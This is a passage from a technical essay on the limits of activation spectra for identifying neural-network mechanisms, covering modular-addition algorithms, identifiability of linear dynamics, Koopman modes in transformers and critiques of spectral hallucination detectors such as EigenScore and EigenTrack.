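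The correlations within a run are easy to overrate because loss falls during training, and any quantity that rises steadily over the same period will correlate strongly and negatively with it. Similarly, width can change both the participation ratio and the perplexity without one affecting the other.

The experiments on design choices are more informative. Jha and Reagen trained models from scratch with different normalisation, activation functions, position encodings and optimisers, so the comparisons support causal claims about what changes the spectrum. For example, removing the normalisation layers from a GELU model left the early layers with most of their variance in a few directions even after the nonlinearity. In the corresponding ReLU models, the first two blocks raised the participation ratio by a factor of about 20 to 300. The ReLU model without normalisation also reached a lower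 perplexity than the GELU one (2.99 against 3.22), although GELU was slightly better with normalisation.

However, some of the same comparisons are evidence against treating a higher participation ratio as better in itself. Jha and Reagen constrained the feed-forward weights of a model without normalisation layers in several ways. One constraint raised the participation ratio above 600 and gave a perplexity of 3.12, while another kept the ratio near 200 and gave a lower perplexity of 3.00. A large increase in the ratio across the nonlinearity is not a reliable sign of quality either. Models trained with AdamW had much larger increases in their early layers than models trained with Muon, a newer optimiser, yet the Muon models had lower perplexity. Their spectra were already spread out before the nonlinearity, so there was less room for the ratio to increase.

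Jha and Reagen interpret the rise as evidence that the nonlinearity "reinjects" variance into unused directions, adds degrees of freedom and helps to disentangle features. A two-unit layer shows how much of this goes beyond the measurements. Let the units' weighted sums be z and −z, where z is a standard Gaussian variable. Before ReLU, all the variance lies along one direction, so the eigenvalues are (2, 0) and the participation ratio is 1. After ReLU, one unit equals z when z is positive, the other equals −z when z is negative, and both are otherwise zero. The eigenvalues become (0.50, 0.18), and the participation ratio rises to

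(0.50 + 0.18)² / (0.50² + 0.18²) ≈ 1.64

The total variance has fallen from 2 to 0.68, and the layer still represents only one number, z. ReLU has bent a line into two perpendicular rays, which raises the embedding dimension to two but leaves the intrinsic dimension at one.

The architecture should also produce some increase in the number of directions. In a standard GPT-2 block, a vector of 768 numbers feeds 3,072 hidden units, so their weighted sums vary in at most 768 directions. Applying a nonlinear function to these sums can spread the activations over many more directions, even if the weights are random.

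Supporting the claim about disentanglement requires measuring the features themselves, because a rotation can mix features across units without changing the eigenvalues. Jha and Reagen acknowledge that their measures do not directly predict how well a model performs on later tasks.

### Two ways to add on a clock

We can compare spectra and algorithms more closely in small trained networks. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on modular addition, the clock-face arithmetic mentioned earlier. They used the numbers 0 to 58, but the algorithms are easier to follow on a twelve-hour clock.

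Both algorithms start by placing the numbers evenly around a circle. If w is the angle between neighbours, the number a has the embedding (cos wa, sin wa). The "clock" algorithm multiplies components of the embeddings of a and b and combines the products to obtain (cos w(a + b), sin w(a + b)), the point on the circle for the sum. For 10 and 3, the angles add up to 390 degrees, which is the position of 1.

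The "pizza" algorithm averages the two embeddings instead. On a twelve-hour clock, 2 + 4 and 8 + 10 both equal 6. The midpoint of 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, and the midpoint of 8 and 10 lies in the direction of 9, so both midpoints are on the same line through the centre. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network has to identify the midpoint's line regardless of which side of the centre the midpoint is on. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU units. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10.

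An embedding of evenly spaced points on a circle has two equal eigenvalues. Trained networks use several circles with different spacings. Three circles of equal radius give six equal eigenvalues and a participation ratio of 6. These values don't depend on which algorithm uses the circles afterwards, so the two algorithms can have identical embedding spectra.

The two algorithms can have the same spectrum, up to scale, even after their computations diverge. Over all pairs of inputs, the clock's combined points are spread evenly around the circle, with eigenvalues of 1/2 and 1/2. The pizza's midpoints are scattered inside the circle, with eigenvalues of 1/4 and 1/4. When each spectrum is scaled to sum to one, the two are identical, and both have a participation ratio of 2.

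The two networks that Zhong and colleagues analysed most closely only partly match this picture. They identified the pizza algorithm in a network with uniform attention, which gives both inputs equal weight, and the clock algorithm in one with ordinary learned attention. In both, the leading principal components of the embedding traced almost perfect waves, scoring about 99.8 per cent on a measure of circularity. But the pizza network's embedding contained six circles, three of which compensated for the failures at opposite points and contributed little to the final answers. The clock network achieved perfect accuracy with its first three circles alone. The full embedding spectra may therefore differ, even though each circle contributes a pair of equal eigenvalues in both networks.

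Zhong and colleagues distinguished the algorithms using information that no spectrum contains. They measured how the score for an answer responds to a small change in each input's embedding. The pizza algorithm treats the two inputs alike, so the responses should match, while the clock's multiplication generally makes them differ. The average similarity was 99 per cent in the first network and 33 per cent in the second. The pizza algorithm is also weak when the inputs are at opposite points, so its score for the correct answer should depend on the distance between them. The score depended strongly on this distance in the first network but not in the second. After they isolated single circles in the first network's embedding, the pizza formula explained over 99 per cent of the variance in the network's output scores, and the clock formula explained about 75 per cent.

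### Whether the two algorithms are really distinct

Later work has questioned whether trained networks contain two separate algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clocks, pizzas and the solutions of simpler networks all carry out one abstract procedure. In this procedure, each group of units responds to a set of neighbouring candidate answers on its own circle, and the correct answer is the one all the groups agree on. They prove that the number of circles needed for reliable answers grows only logarithmically with the modulus, and the trained networks followed that pattern. They accept that very different low-level circuits can carry out the steps.

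Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, also dispute the low-level difference. They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues published, grouped each network's hidden units by the circle they used, and applied principal component analysis to the weighted sums in one group from each network. In both groups, the first two components explained more than 99 per cent of the variance.

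This doesn't settle the dispute by itself, because a clock's circle and a pizza's disc would both have two equal components. The arrangement of the points is stronger evidence, because they formed a filled disc in both networks, whereas the clock algorithm predicts a circle. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair of inputs activated each unit most. The results for the two kinds of attention were almost indistinguishable. They also counted holes in the activations, since a circle encloses one and a disc does not, and found that the first layers of both kinds of network were mostly disc-like. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in these networks.

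That conclusion depends on a model of the hidden units. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues assume that each unit's weighted sum is a wave in a plus a wave in b of the same frequency. The sums form a disc spanning two dimensions if the two waves always have matching offsets, and a torus spanning four if the offsets are independent. A clock cannot occur under these assumptions. The measurements support the assumptions for the first hidden layer, but the study covers only modular addition. A shared disc in that layer also does not explain the difference in how the output scores responded to the two inputs.

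If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, clocks and pizzas are a poor example of different trained mechanisms with the same spectrum, because the networks share most of the mechanism as well. The calculation for the idealised algorithms still holds. Their experiments also included a network that received the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. In this network, each group of units had four components with about 25 per cent of the variance each, and the points formed a torus. The spectrum clearly separates this network from the others, yet Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues regard all of them as variants of one solution, because the disc is a linear projection of the torus. Whether the extra two components mark a different mechanism therefore depends on which solutions the investigator treats as equivalent.

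## Wiring and time: different dynamics behind one covariance

So far we have treated a layer's activations as an unordered collection, but in many networks the activations at one step produce those at the next. A recurrent network feeds its activity back into itself, and a transformer passes the residual stream through one block after another. The connections that carry activity from step to step are part of the mechanism, and very different connections can produce the same covariance matrix. For a linear system with noise, we can write down all the connections that produce a given covariance matrix.

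### From connections to covariance

Let x(t) be the column of activations of d units at time t, and suppose that

x(t + 1) = A x(t) + ε(t)

The entry of A in row i and column j is the strength of the connection from unit j to unit i. The noise ε(t) has mean zero and covariance matrix Q, and is independent of all earlier activity. If S(t) is the covariance matrix of x(t), then

S(t + 1) = E[(Ax + ε)(Ax + ε)ᵀ] = A S(t) Aᵀ + Q

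because the products of x and ε average zero. If every eigenvalue of A has an absolute value below 1, old activity fades and the covariance settles at a matrix S that satisfies

S = A S Aᵀ + Q

For a single unit this becomes s = a²s + q, so s = q/(1 − a²). With a = 0.5 and q = 1, the variance is 4/3. A unit with a = −0.5 has the same variance, although its activity reverses sign at every step instead of fading smoothly.

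### All the connections that fit

With more units, the ambiguity goes well beyond a sign. Suppose that we know both S and Q exactly, that Q is positive definite (the noise has some variance in every direction), and that S − Q has no negative eigenvalues. Then every solution has the form

A = (S − Q)^(1/2) U S^(−1/2)

where U is an orthogonal matrix. Substituting this into A S Aᵀ gives (S − Q)^(1/2) UUᵀ (S − Q)^(1/2) = S − Q, as the stationary equation requires. Conversely, if A is any solution, the matrix B = A S^(1/2) satisfies BBᵀ = S − Q, and the polar decomposition writes every such B as (S − Q)^(1/2) U.

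All these systems are stable. If Aᵀw = λw, multiplying the stationary equation by w\* (the conjugate transpose of w) on the left and by w on the right gives w\*Sw = |λ|² w\*Sw + w\*Qw. The last term is positive, so |λ| is below 1.

For 768 units, U has 294,528 free parameters, so the connections remain uncertain even when we know the activation spectrum, the principal directions and the exact noise covariance. The spectrum alone also omits the principal directions, which take another 294,528 parameters to specify.

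The simplest case has two units with Q = I and S = (4/3)I. Then S − Q = (1/3)I, and the formula reduces to A = U/2. The table shows four choices of U and how each system changes the activation (8, 0), ignoring noise.

| U | Connections | Next three activations |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | each unit excites itself | (4, 0), (2, 0), (1, 0) |
| Swap | each unit excites the other | (0, 4), (2, 0), (0, 1) |
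| Quarter turn | first excites second, second inhibits first | (0, 4), (−2, 0), (0, −1) |
| Reverse quarter turn | second excites first, first inhibits second | (0, −4), (−2, 0), (0, 1) |

The decaying system in the top row has no connections between its units, while the other three have only connections between units. The covariance between units is still zero in all four. If the noise is Gaussian, the activations at any one time also have the same round Gaussian distribution in all four systems, so we cannot use the higher-order statistics that worked for the exclusive-or layer to distinguish them. If we do not know Q, we cannot even tell from S whether there are connections, because A = 0 with Q = (4/3)I gives the same S.

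### Adding the lagged covariance

The lagged covariance compares activations at one step with those at a later step. For a lag of one step it is

Γ = E[x(t + 1) x(t)ᵀ] = AS

In the two-unit example, Γ = (2/3)U, which differs for each row of the table. Each unit's activity predicts only its own next value in the decaying system, and only the other unit's next value in the quarter-turn system.

If S is invertible, A = ΓS⁻¹, and the stationary equation then gives Q. The covariance S and the lagged covariance Γ therefore determine the whole linear system. We need the full matrix Γ, not just its singular values, since every singular value of (2/3)U is 2/3. We also need the order of the activations, because shuffling the time steps leaves S unchanged but destroys Γ. Analyses that pool tokens without regard to order, such as Jha and Reagen's, therefore cannot recover Γ.

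The calculation assumes that we have recorded every relevant unit. Suppose an unrecorded unit sends the same signal to one recorded unit after one step and to another after two. The first recorded unit's activity will then predict the second's one step later, and ΓS⁻¹ will show a connection between them even though none exists.

Interventions can distinguish some of these systems without a record of when each activation occurred. If we add a constant input c, the average activation settles at (I − A)⁻¹c. With an input of 1 to the first unit, the decaying system settles at (2, 0) and the quarter-turn system at (0.8, 0.4). The second unit responds only in the quarter-turn system, where it receives a connection from the first.

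Which units we drive affects what we can learn about the connections. Zweig, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Identifiability of Interventional Stochastic Differential Equations*, construct pairs of n-variable systems with different connections but the same stationary distribution. The two distributions still match when an experimenter drives any one of n − r of the variables. In this construction, those n − r variables influence none of the others, so driving them gives no information about the connections among the remaining r.

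### Snapshots and reversed connections

Researchers in other fields often have only a snapshot, such as a tissue sample from a single biopsy, and have studied what they can infer from it. They usually work in continuous time, where a drift matrix M replaces A, the noise has covariance C, and the stationary equation becomes

MS + SMᵀ + C = 0

*Identifiability in Continuous Lyapunov Models* (2022) counts equations and unknowns. Because the equation is symmetric, p variables give only p(p + 1)/2 constraints on the p² entries of M, so the covariance cannot determine M without assumptions about M's structure. The solutions are M = (K − C/2)S⁻¹, where K is any antisymmetric matrix (Kᵀ = −K). In two dimensions, K has one free number, which sets how fast the activity circulates and in which direction.

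If C is unknown, so is the overall speed, because doubling both M and C leaves S unchanged. But assumptions about the wiring can help identify M. *On the Lasso for Graphical Continuous Lyapunov Models* (2022) notes that if C is known and each variable influences only itself and later variables in a known order, the covariance determines M uniquely. *Identifiability from Stationary Covariance in Linear SDEs with Reciprocal Interactions* (2026) studies wiring diagrams in which variables influence each other, and cases where some variables are unrecorded.

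Even when the wiring diagram is known, the covariance matrix does not always determine the sign of a connection. *Sign Identifiability of Causal Effects in Stationary Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2026) includes a system in which H influences X and Y, and X also influences Y. Some covariance matrices determine whether X raises or lowers Y, while others are compatible with both. Neither set of matrices has measure zero, so neither case is negligible.

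Non-Gaussian noise offers another way to identify the connections. *Identifiability and Estimation in Continuous Lyapunov Models* (Recke and Hansen, 2026) proves that higher-order statistics of the snapshot then determine M for almost all parameter values, if the wiring diagram is connected. The one-unit system from earlier suggests why. If its noise has a third moment of 1, its activity has a third moment of 1/(1 − a³), which is 1.14 for a = 0.5 and 0.89 for a = −0.5.

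Two models can have the same covariance even if every connection in one is reversed in the other. This ambiguity is particularly important because the reversal exchanges cause and effect. Schlicke (2026), in *Identifiability of a linear dynamical reaction-diffusion system with directed interactions*, gives an example with tumour cells, killer immune cells and macrophages. In the original model, the killer cells reduce the tumour (−0.6) and the tumour attracts killer cells (0.7). Transposing the interaction matrix gives a model in which the killer cells promote the tumour and the tumour suppresses them. Schlicke adjusted the noise covariance so that both models had exactly the same covariance matrix at one spatial scale. This changed the noise variances only from 1, 0.9 and 1.2 to about 0.90, 1.01 and 1.20. Some diagnostics of attention in language models also give the same value for a matrix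 and its transpose.

Comparing covariance matrices at several spatial scales distinguishes the two tumour models. Cell diffusion smooths fine patterns faster than coarse ones, so the effective drift matrix changes with scale. The models' covariances differed by up to about 11 per cent at the coarse end of the range and 9 per cent at the fine end. Schlicke proves that for almost all parameter values, the covariances at all spatial scales determine the interactions, diffusion rates and noise, up to a common time scale. For three kinds of cell, seven spatial scales are enough.

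This requires the noise covariance to be the same at every scale, and there are exceptions even then. One resembles the quarter-turn example: if the diffusion rates, the noise and the symmetric part of the interactions are all proportional to the identity matrix, circulation does not affect the covariance at any scale. The theorem assumes perfect measurements, and Schlicke leaves a practical method for real tissue to future work.

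### Eigenvalues tracked over training or tokens

Researchers also follow spectra over many training checkpoints or token positions. A sequence of spectra does not show whether the leading direction stayed the same from step to step, because the activations could be rotated differently at each step without changing any of the spectra.

For example, suppose that at four checkpoints a network's activations have variance 9, 6, 4 and 1 along one direction, and 1, 4, 6 and 9 along a perpendicular direction. Sorting the eigenvalues gives the spectra (9, 1), (6, 4), (6, 4) and (9, 1). A second network has variance 9, 6, 6 and 9 along the first direction and 1, 4, 4 and 1 along the other, so its four spectra are the same. The leading eigenvalue falls and recovers in both networks, but in the first it recovers because another direction replaced the one that lost variance, while in the second the same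 direction regained its variance.

The same uncertainty applies to the expansion and later contraction of effective rank that Li and colleagues found during language-model training. Effective rank would be the same whether the contraction restored the directions that dominated before the expansion or favoured new ones.

Comparing the covariance matrices at different checkpoints can distinguish the two networks. We take unit vectors along the leading principal directions at two checkpoints and square their dot product. The result is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Between the first and last checkpoints, it is 0 in the first network and 1 in the second. If the largest eigenvalues are nearly equal, small errors can change the leading direction completely, so it is safer to compare the subspaces spanned by several leading directions. Even a direction that stays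 the same may come to carry different information, because swapping activations between inputs does not change the covariance.

Even a sequence of covariance matrices does not always identify the dynamics. The table shows the decaying and quarter-turn systems over time, starting with two uncorrelated units whose variances are 16 and 4.

| Step | Variances, decay | Variances, quarter turn | Spectrum of both |
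|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16, 4 | 16, 4 | 16, 4 |
| 1 | 5, 2 | 2, 5 | 5, 2 |
| 2 | 2.25, 1.5 | 2.25, 1.5 | 2.25, 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.56, 1.38 | 1.38, 1.56 | 1.56, 1.38 |

The participation ratio rises from 1.47 to 1.99 in both systems. Their covariance matrices differ at steps 1 and 3, when the leading direction is the first unit in one system and the second unit in the other. But the reverse quarter turn has the same covariance matrices as the quarter turn at every step, because its A has the opposite sign, which cancels in A S Aᵀ. We need the covariance between steps to find out which way the activity turns.

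### Separating sources by their timing

Lagged covariances can also resolve the ambiguity that whitening leaves in independent component analysis. Earlier, two accounts of a two-unit layer gave the same covariance matrix, with variances of 5 and a covariance of 4. The units might be 2a + b and a + 2b, or (3p + q)/√2 and (3p − q)/√2. If the sources are Gaussian, the distribution of activations at a single time cannot distinguish the two accounts.

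Suppose the first account is correct, a has a correlation of 0.8 with its own previous value, and b has a correlation of 0.2 with its own. The sources are uncorrelated with each other at every lag. The units then have covariances of 4 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 3.4 and 0.8 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.6 with their own previous values. Each unit's covariance with the other's previous value is 2 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2 = 2. The second account makes the first two covariances equal however strongly p and q correlate with their own previous values, so the data rule it out.

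We can also recover the sources directly from the matrix ΓS⁻¹, which has rows (1, −0.4) and (0.4, 0). Its eigenvalues, 0.8 and 0.2, are the sources' correlations over time. Its eigenvectors, (2, 1) and (1, 2), are the directions in which a and b enter the layer.

This works because the same mixing matrix appears at every lag. *Generic uniqueness of a structured matrix factorization* (2016) writes the covariance at lag τ as, for real signals,

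C_τ = M D_τ Mᵀ

where M is now the mixing matrix and D_τ is diagonal. Belouchrani, Abed-Meraim and colleagues (1997), in *A blind source separation technique using second-order statistics*, introduced a method that uses several such matrices together. After whitening, joint diagonalisation searches for the one rotation that makes all the lagged covariances as close to diagonal as possible. The method is now known as SOBI, for second-order blind identification. Miettinen, Illner and colleagues (2014), in *Separation of uncorrelated stationary time series using autocovariance matrices*, mention brain imaging and economic data among the uses of source separation.

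A single lag gives an exact solution, but according to *On the blind source separation of human electroencephalogram by approximate joint diagonalization* (2008), methods based on only two matrices are very sensitive to errors in estimating them. Using several lags also helps when two sources have the same autocorrelation at one of them. For example, two sources that both have an autocorrelation of 0.5 at lag one, but 0.25 and −0.25 at lag two, can be separated using lag two but not lag one.

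*Iterative Blind Source Separation by Decorrelation*, by Aïssa-El-Bey, Abed-Meraim and Grenier, gives the general condition that any two sources must have linearly independent lists of covariances over time. *Determining the signal dimension in second order source separation* (2018) points out that the method cannot distinguish two sources with identical covariances at every chosen lag. The sources may still be Gaussian, which *Blind source separation in 3rd generation gravitational-wave detectors* (2024) lists among the method's features.

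Changes in the sources' variances can be used instead of lags. If a has variance 1 in one stretch of text and 4 in the next, while b stays at 1, the covariance matrices for the two stretches are enough to recover both directions. This method requires the mixing to stay fixed, which is plausible for successive stretches of text in a trained network but not for training checkpoints, because training changes the weights.

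The assumption that the sources are uncorrelated at every lag is strong. The quarter-turn system, for example, has no such sources. Each unit's activity depends on the other's previous activity, and no real rotation makes the system's lagged covariance diagonal. Features in a language model may also be correlated, as the names of neighbouring months are, so joint diagonalisation could return directions that do not correspond to features.

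### Layers as time steps

In *Intrinsic Structure*, Dhor and Chen (2026) apply a related method to transformers, with layers as the time steps. They follow the residual stream at one token position from layer to layer. They treat what attention brings in from other positions as an external input, and the feed-forward block as the system's own dynamics. Because the block is nonlinear, they first compute a set of linear and nonlinear functions of the activation. They then fit a transition matrix A that predicts the values of these functions at the next layer from their current values and the attention input.

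This approach is named after the Koopman operator, which describes nonlinear dynamics as a linear operation on functions of the state. The eigenvectors of A are called modes. A mode grows from layer to layer if its eigenvalue's absolute value is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

Dhor and Chen prove that, under certain conditions, researchers can recover the eigenvalues of the transition operator A from M samples with an error proportional to 1/√M. These eigenvalues are not the activation spectrum. The decaying system has transition eigenvalues of 0.5 and 0.5, and the quarter-turn system has 0.5i and −0.5i, although both have the activation spectrum (4/3, 4/3).

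The transition eigenvalues also stay the same when rescaling a unit changes the activation spectrum. Rescaling a unit by 10 changed one layer's activation spectrum from (1, 1) to (100, 1). The same rescaling turns a transition matrix A into DAD⁻¹, where D is the diagonal matrix of scale factors, and DAD⁻¹ has the same eigenvalues as A. But the transition spectrum does not identify the wiring either, because every matrix has the same eigenvalues as its transpose, as with the quarter turn and its reverse.

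Dhor and Chen fitted A to separate halves of the data and measured how fast the disagreement between the two fits shrank as the number of samples increased. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the largest of the three models, the exponent was −0.506, close to the predicted −0.5. For GPT-2 small it was −0.286, so four times as much data reduced the disagreement by about a third instead of half.

A different check supports the idea that the eigenvalues describe real dynamics. The norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer. When Dhor and Chen included its logarithm among the functions, the largest eigenvalue matched the measured growth per layer to within 3 per cent in all three models.

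### Modes and principal directions

Dhor and Chen also prove that if A is non-normal, meaning that it has no full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, its modes cannot all coincide with the principal directions of the activations, which are always perpendicular. The transition matrix in the source-separation example is non-normal. Its modes lie along (2, 1) and (1, 2), while the principal directions of the activations lie along (1, 1) and (1, −1).

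The condition number of the eigenvectors measures how far they are from perpendicular. It is the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of the matrix whose columns are the unit-length eigenvectors. It is 1 for perpendicular eigenvectors and 3 in the source-separation example. Dhor and Chen report 78.7 for GPT-2 small, 38.2 for Gemma-2-2B and 494.7 for Qwen3-8B-Base. In their convergence experiments, they report 236.5, 130.0 and 53.2 for the same models, so the ranking of the models is not reliable, but all six values are far above 1.

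Unlike the eigenvalues, the condition number depends on the choice of coordinates. Whitening the source-separation example would make its modes perpendicular and reduce the condition number to 1. Dhor and Chen whitened their functions before fitting A, so unequal variances cannot explain the large condition numbers they found. In whitened coordinates, modes that are far from perpendicular must have correlated activity, so they are not the uncorrelated sources that joint diagonalisation seeks.

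Dhor and Chen tested which directions matter more for behaviour using indirect object identification, a task in which the model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". They measured the logit difference, the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the other one. GPT-2 small averaged 3.23 across 4,096 prompts. They then removed selected directions from its activations at layer 9.

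| Directions removed | Share of logit difference lost, 8 directions | Share lost, 32 directions |
|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 60% | 67% |
| Modes | 25% | 41% |
| Random | at most 7% | at most 7% |

The modes clearly affect the behaviour, but the principal components affect it more. This is consistent with the theorem, which predicts only that the two sets of directions differ, not which is more useful. Dhor and Chen add that the theorem describes the fitted linear system with random inputs that are independent across layers, whereas the experiment used raw activations and real attention. The theorem also does not establish that the two sets differ greatly in every non-normal system.

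The advantage of principal components over the modes shrinks when predicting more distant layers. Dhor and Chen used each set of directions to predict the residual stream at later layers, on a scale where 0 is the best possible prediction from that many directions and 1 is the prediction from random ones. The gap between the two sets was 0.48 one layer ahead and 0.12 nine layers ahead. The modes never predicted better than the principal components.

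Researchers can recover the eigenvalues reliably without recovering the same circuit each time. When Dhor and Chen selected the 16 modes that contributed most to the task, the subspaces from independent samples had a median agreement of only 0.29. The eigenvalues also depend on modeling choices, such as treating attention as an external input even though it is computed from the residual stream. Removing the part of the attention input that the current state predicts shifted the eigenvalues five to nine times as much as they differed between two halves of the data.

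Dhor and Chen hoped to use the eigenvalues to test whether two models work the same way. By their criterion, the models differed in all 36 comparisons between model families, but also in all nine comparisons between Pythia models that differed only in their random starting weights. They attribute this to fitting the functions separately for each model, which introduces an error that more data does not remove. Models from the same family still tended to have closer eigenvalues, so Dhor and Chen propose comparing the difference between two models with the differences between retrained copies of each.

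## Spectral warnings of model failure: what they detect and what they leave unexplained

A spectrum that does not identify a mechanism could still serve as a warning if it changes reliably when a model fails. Detectors such as EigenScore and EigenTrack use this idea to find hallucinations, which are fluent but false outputs. EigenScore compares several answers to the same question, and EigenTrack follows a single answer token by token.

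### Comparing several answers

Chen, Liu and colleagues introduced EigenScore in *INSIDE* (2024). The model generates several answers to the same question, with words sampled partly at random, and each answer contributes one vector of activations from a hidden layer. EigenScore is the average logarithm of the eigenvalues of these vectors' covariance matrix, which has one row and one column per answer. A small constant added to the matrix's diagonal keeps the logarithms finite.

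Suppose two answers have vectors that each have variance 1 across the layer's units. If their covariance is 0.9, the eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1, and the average logarithm is −0.83. If their covariance is 0, both eigenvalues are 1 and the average logarithm is 0. A higher score therefore means the answers have less in common.

EigenScore is based on the idea that a model will answer a repeated question consistently if it has learned the answer and inconsistently if it hasn't. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time gets a low score, so the method misses such errors.

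### Following one answer token by token

*EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) tests for hallucination using only one answer. At each token, it joins the activations of several layers into one vector and stacks the vectors for the most recent tokens into a table. It then calculates 22 summaries of the table's eigenvalues, including the largest eigenvalues, the gaps between eigenvalues, the spectral entropy and the distance from the Marchenko–Pastur law for random numbers. A small recurrent network, trained on labelled answers, uses the sequence of summaries to classify the answer as factual or hallucinated. The sequence shows how the spectrum changes from token to token, but it still does not show which directions carry the variance.

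Their formula does not subtract each unit's mean over the window. They argue that LayerNorm centres the activations, but LayerNorm subtracts the mean across units instead. The largest eigenvalue may therefore partly reflect the average activation rather than variation around it.

They measure performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. If two hallucinated answers score 0.9 and 0.4 and two correct ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the hallucinated answer scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

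The table shows the results with a gated recurrent unit (GRU), the best of the three recurrent networks they tried.

| Model | Parameters | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMa | 1 billion | 0.842 |
| LLaMa | 3 billion | 0.861 |
| LLaMa | 7 billion | 0.894 |
| Qwen | 1.8 billion | 0.824 |
| Qwen | 7 billion | 0.931 |

On the largest LLaMa model, the rival detectors they tested scored between 0.81 and 0.87, with INSIDE at 0.81.

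Ettori and colleagues found that hallucinated answers had larger leading eigenvalues, higher spectral entropy and spectra closer to the Marchenko–Pastur law. They interpret this as a loss of structure, with the activations drifting towards noise. They also describe the larger leading eigenvalues as variance concentrating in a few directions, which seems to conflict with the higher entropy. The leading eigenvalues and the entropy can both rise if the total variance grows. For example, when a spectrum changes from (4, 1, 1) to (6, 3, 3), its largest eigenvalue rises but the variance becomes less concentrated. That eigenvalue's share falls from two thirds to a half, and the entropy rises from 0.87 to 1.04.

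How they produced the hallucinations matters more for interpreting the results. For each passage they took from HaluEval, a standard collection of factual and hallucinated answers, they asked the model the original question and an unrelated question written by a second model. They treated answers to the original question as factual and answers to the unrelated one as hallucinated, and used a larger model to check consistency. The two groups therefore differ in whether the question fits the passage, as well as in whether the answer is true.

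A detector could do well on this test by recognising that a question does not fit its passage. AUROC rose sharply within the first few tokens of the answer, which the paper attributes to uncertainty building up early. But an unrelated question could also affect the activations from the start, before the model has made any error. A better test would compare true and false answers to questions that all fit their passages.

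### Five causes of one high score

When a question gets a high EigenScore and the model's answer is false, the cause could be any of the five listed in the table. Each is listed with a prediction that would help distinguish it from the others.

| Cause | How it could raise the score | Distinguishing prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | Longer answers have more room to diverge | True and false answers of equal length get equal scores |
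| Repetition | Some of the answers get stuck in a loop | Deleting the repeated text lowers the score, but deleting as much other text does not |
| Change of topic | The answers take up different subjects | The score is normal among answers on the same subject |
| Uncertainty | The model considers several answers plausible | The score stays high at equal length and on one subject, even when the guess is right |
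| Failed retrieval | The model has learned the fact but does not recall it here | Rewording the question brings out the right answer and lowers the score |

These causes can also act together. A model that fails to retrieve a fact may become uncertain, and an uncertain model may write a longer answer. The fifth prediction separates a failed retrieval from a fact the model never learned, since rewording should not help if the model never learned the fact, but it does not show which part of the network failed.

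The causes also need different remedies. Limiting length might fix rambling answers, but it would not supply a missing fact. Most of the evidence concerns length, because length is easy to measure.

### What happens when a judge replaces word overlap

Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) re-examined EigenScore and several other detectors in *The Illusion of Progress*. They had two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answer about 11,600 questions from the NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD datasets. For EigenScore and the other methods that need several answers, they sampled ten per question.

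To calculate AUROC, Janiak and colleagues needed to know which answers were correct. Many earlier studies had used ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer, and counted an answer as hallucinated if its overlap fell below 0.3. They compared these labels with labels from GPT-4o-mini, a language model which they used to judge whether each answer was factually correct.

Word overlap penalises correct answers for being long. One of their examples asks when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the reference answer is "1813". The model replied with a sentence of twelve words that names the author and gives the right year. Only one of the twelve words matches, so precision is 1/12 and recall is 1. The version of ROUGE they used combines the two as

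2 × (1/12) × 1 / (1/12 + 1) = 2/13 ≈ 0.15

The sentence therefore counts as a hallucination. With a one-word reference, any answer longer than five words fails, even if it contains the right word. The effect on the labels was large. When Mistral answered NQ-Open questions without seeing any examples, 7.8 per cent of its answers were correct by word overlap and 39 per cent were correct according to the judge.

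They compared both methods with human verdicts on 200 of Mistral's answers. The judge's agreement with the humans was 0.72, and word overlap's was 0.14. They deliberately chose answers on which the two methods disagreed, so these figures do not show how either performs on typical answers.

For Mistral on NQ-Open, EigenScore's AUROC was 0.873 with the word-overlap labels and 0.669 with the judge's. Janiak and colleagues report this as a fall of 30.4 per cent, calculated relative to the lower figure. Relative to the higher figure, the fall is 23 per cent, and it removes more than half of the margin above chance. Answer length alone, used as a detector, fell from 0.934 to 0.634. It therefore beat EigenScore under the word-overlap labels, which penalise length, and did slightly worse under the judge's.

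EigenScore's correlation with answer length was 0.826 for Llama and 0.894 for Mistral, so a linear function of length would account for about 68 and 80 per cent of the variance in the score. Effective rank, also tested as a detector, had correlations with length of 0.763 and 0.803.

Scored against the judge's labels, EigenScore did not clearly outperform simple measures of answer length. When the models saw five example answers first, the average score for Llama across the three datasets was 0.747 for EigenScore and 0.751 for the standard deviation of the ten answers' lengths. For Mistral, the averages were 0.694 for EigenScore and 0.713 for the mean length of the ten answers.

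They also duplicated sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds length but no information. With answers labeled by word overlap, the detector's AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.964 after four repetitions. Repetition can therefore improve a detector's apparent performance by changing the labels, without any change in the model itself.

However, length may be a consequence of failure. Janiak and colleagues found that false answers tended to be longer even under the judge's labels. They suggest that models add detail to keep a false answer coherent, and that early errors lead to further ones. If so, failure raises the score partly by making answers longer, and removing the effect of length would also remove some real evidence of failure. The correlations alone do not show whether length is a confounder or a result of failure.

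### Attention matrices are a different object

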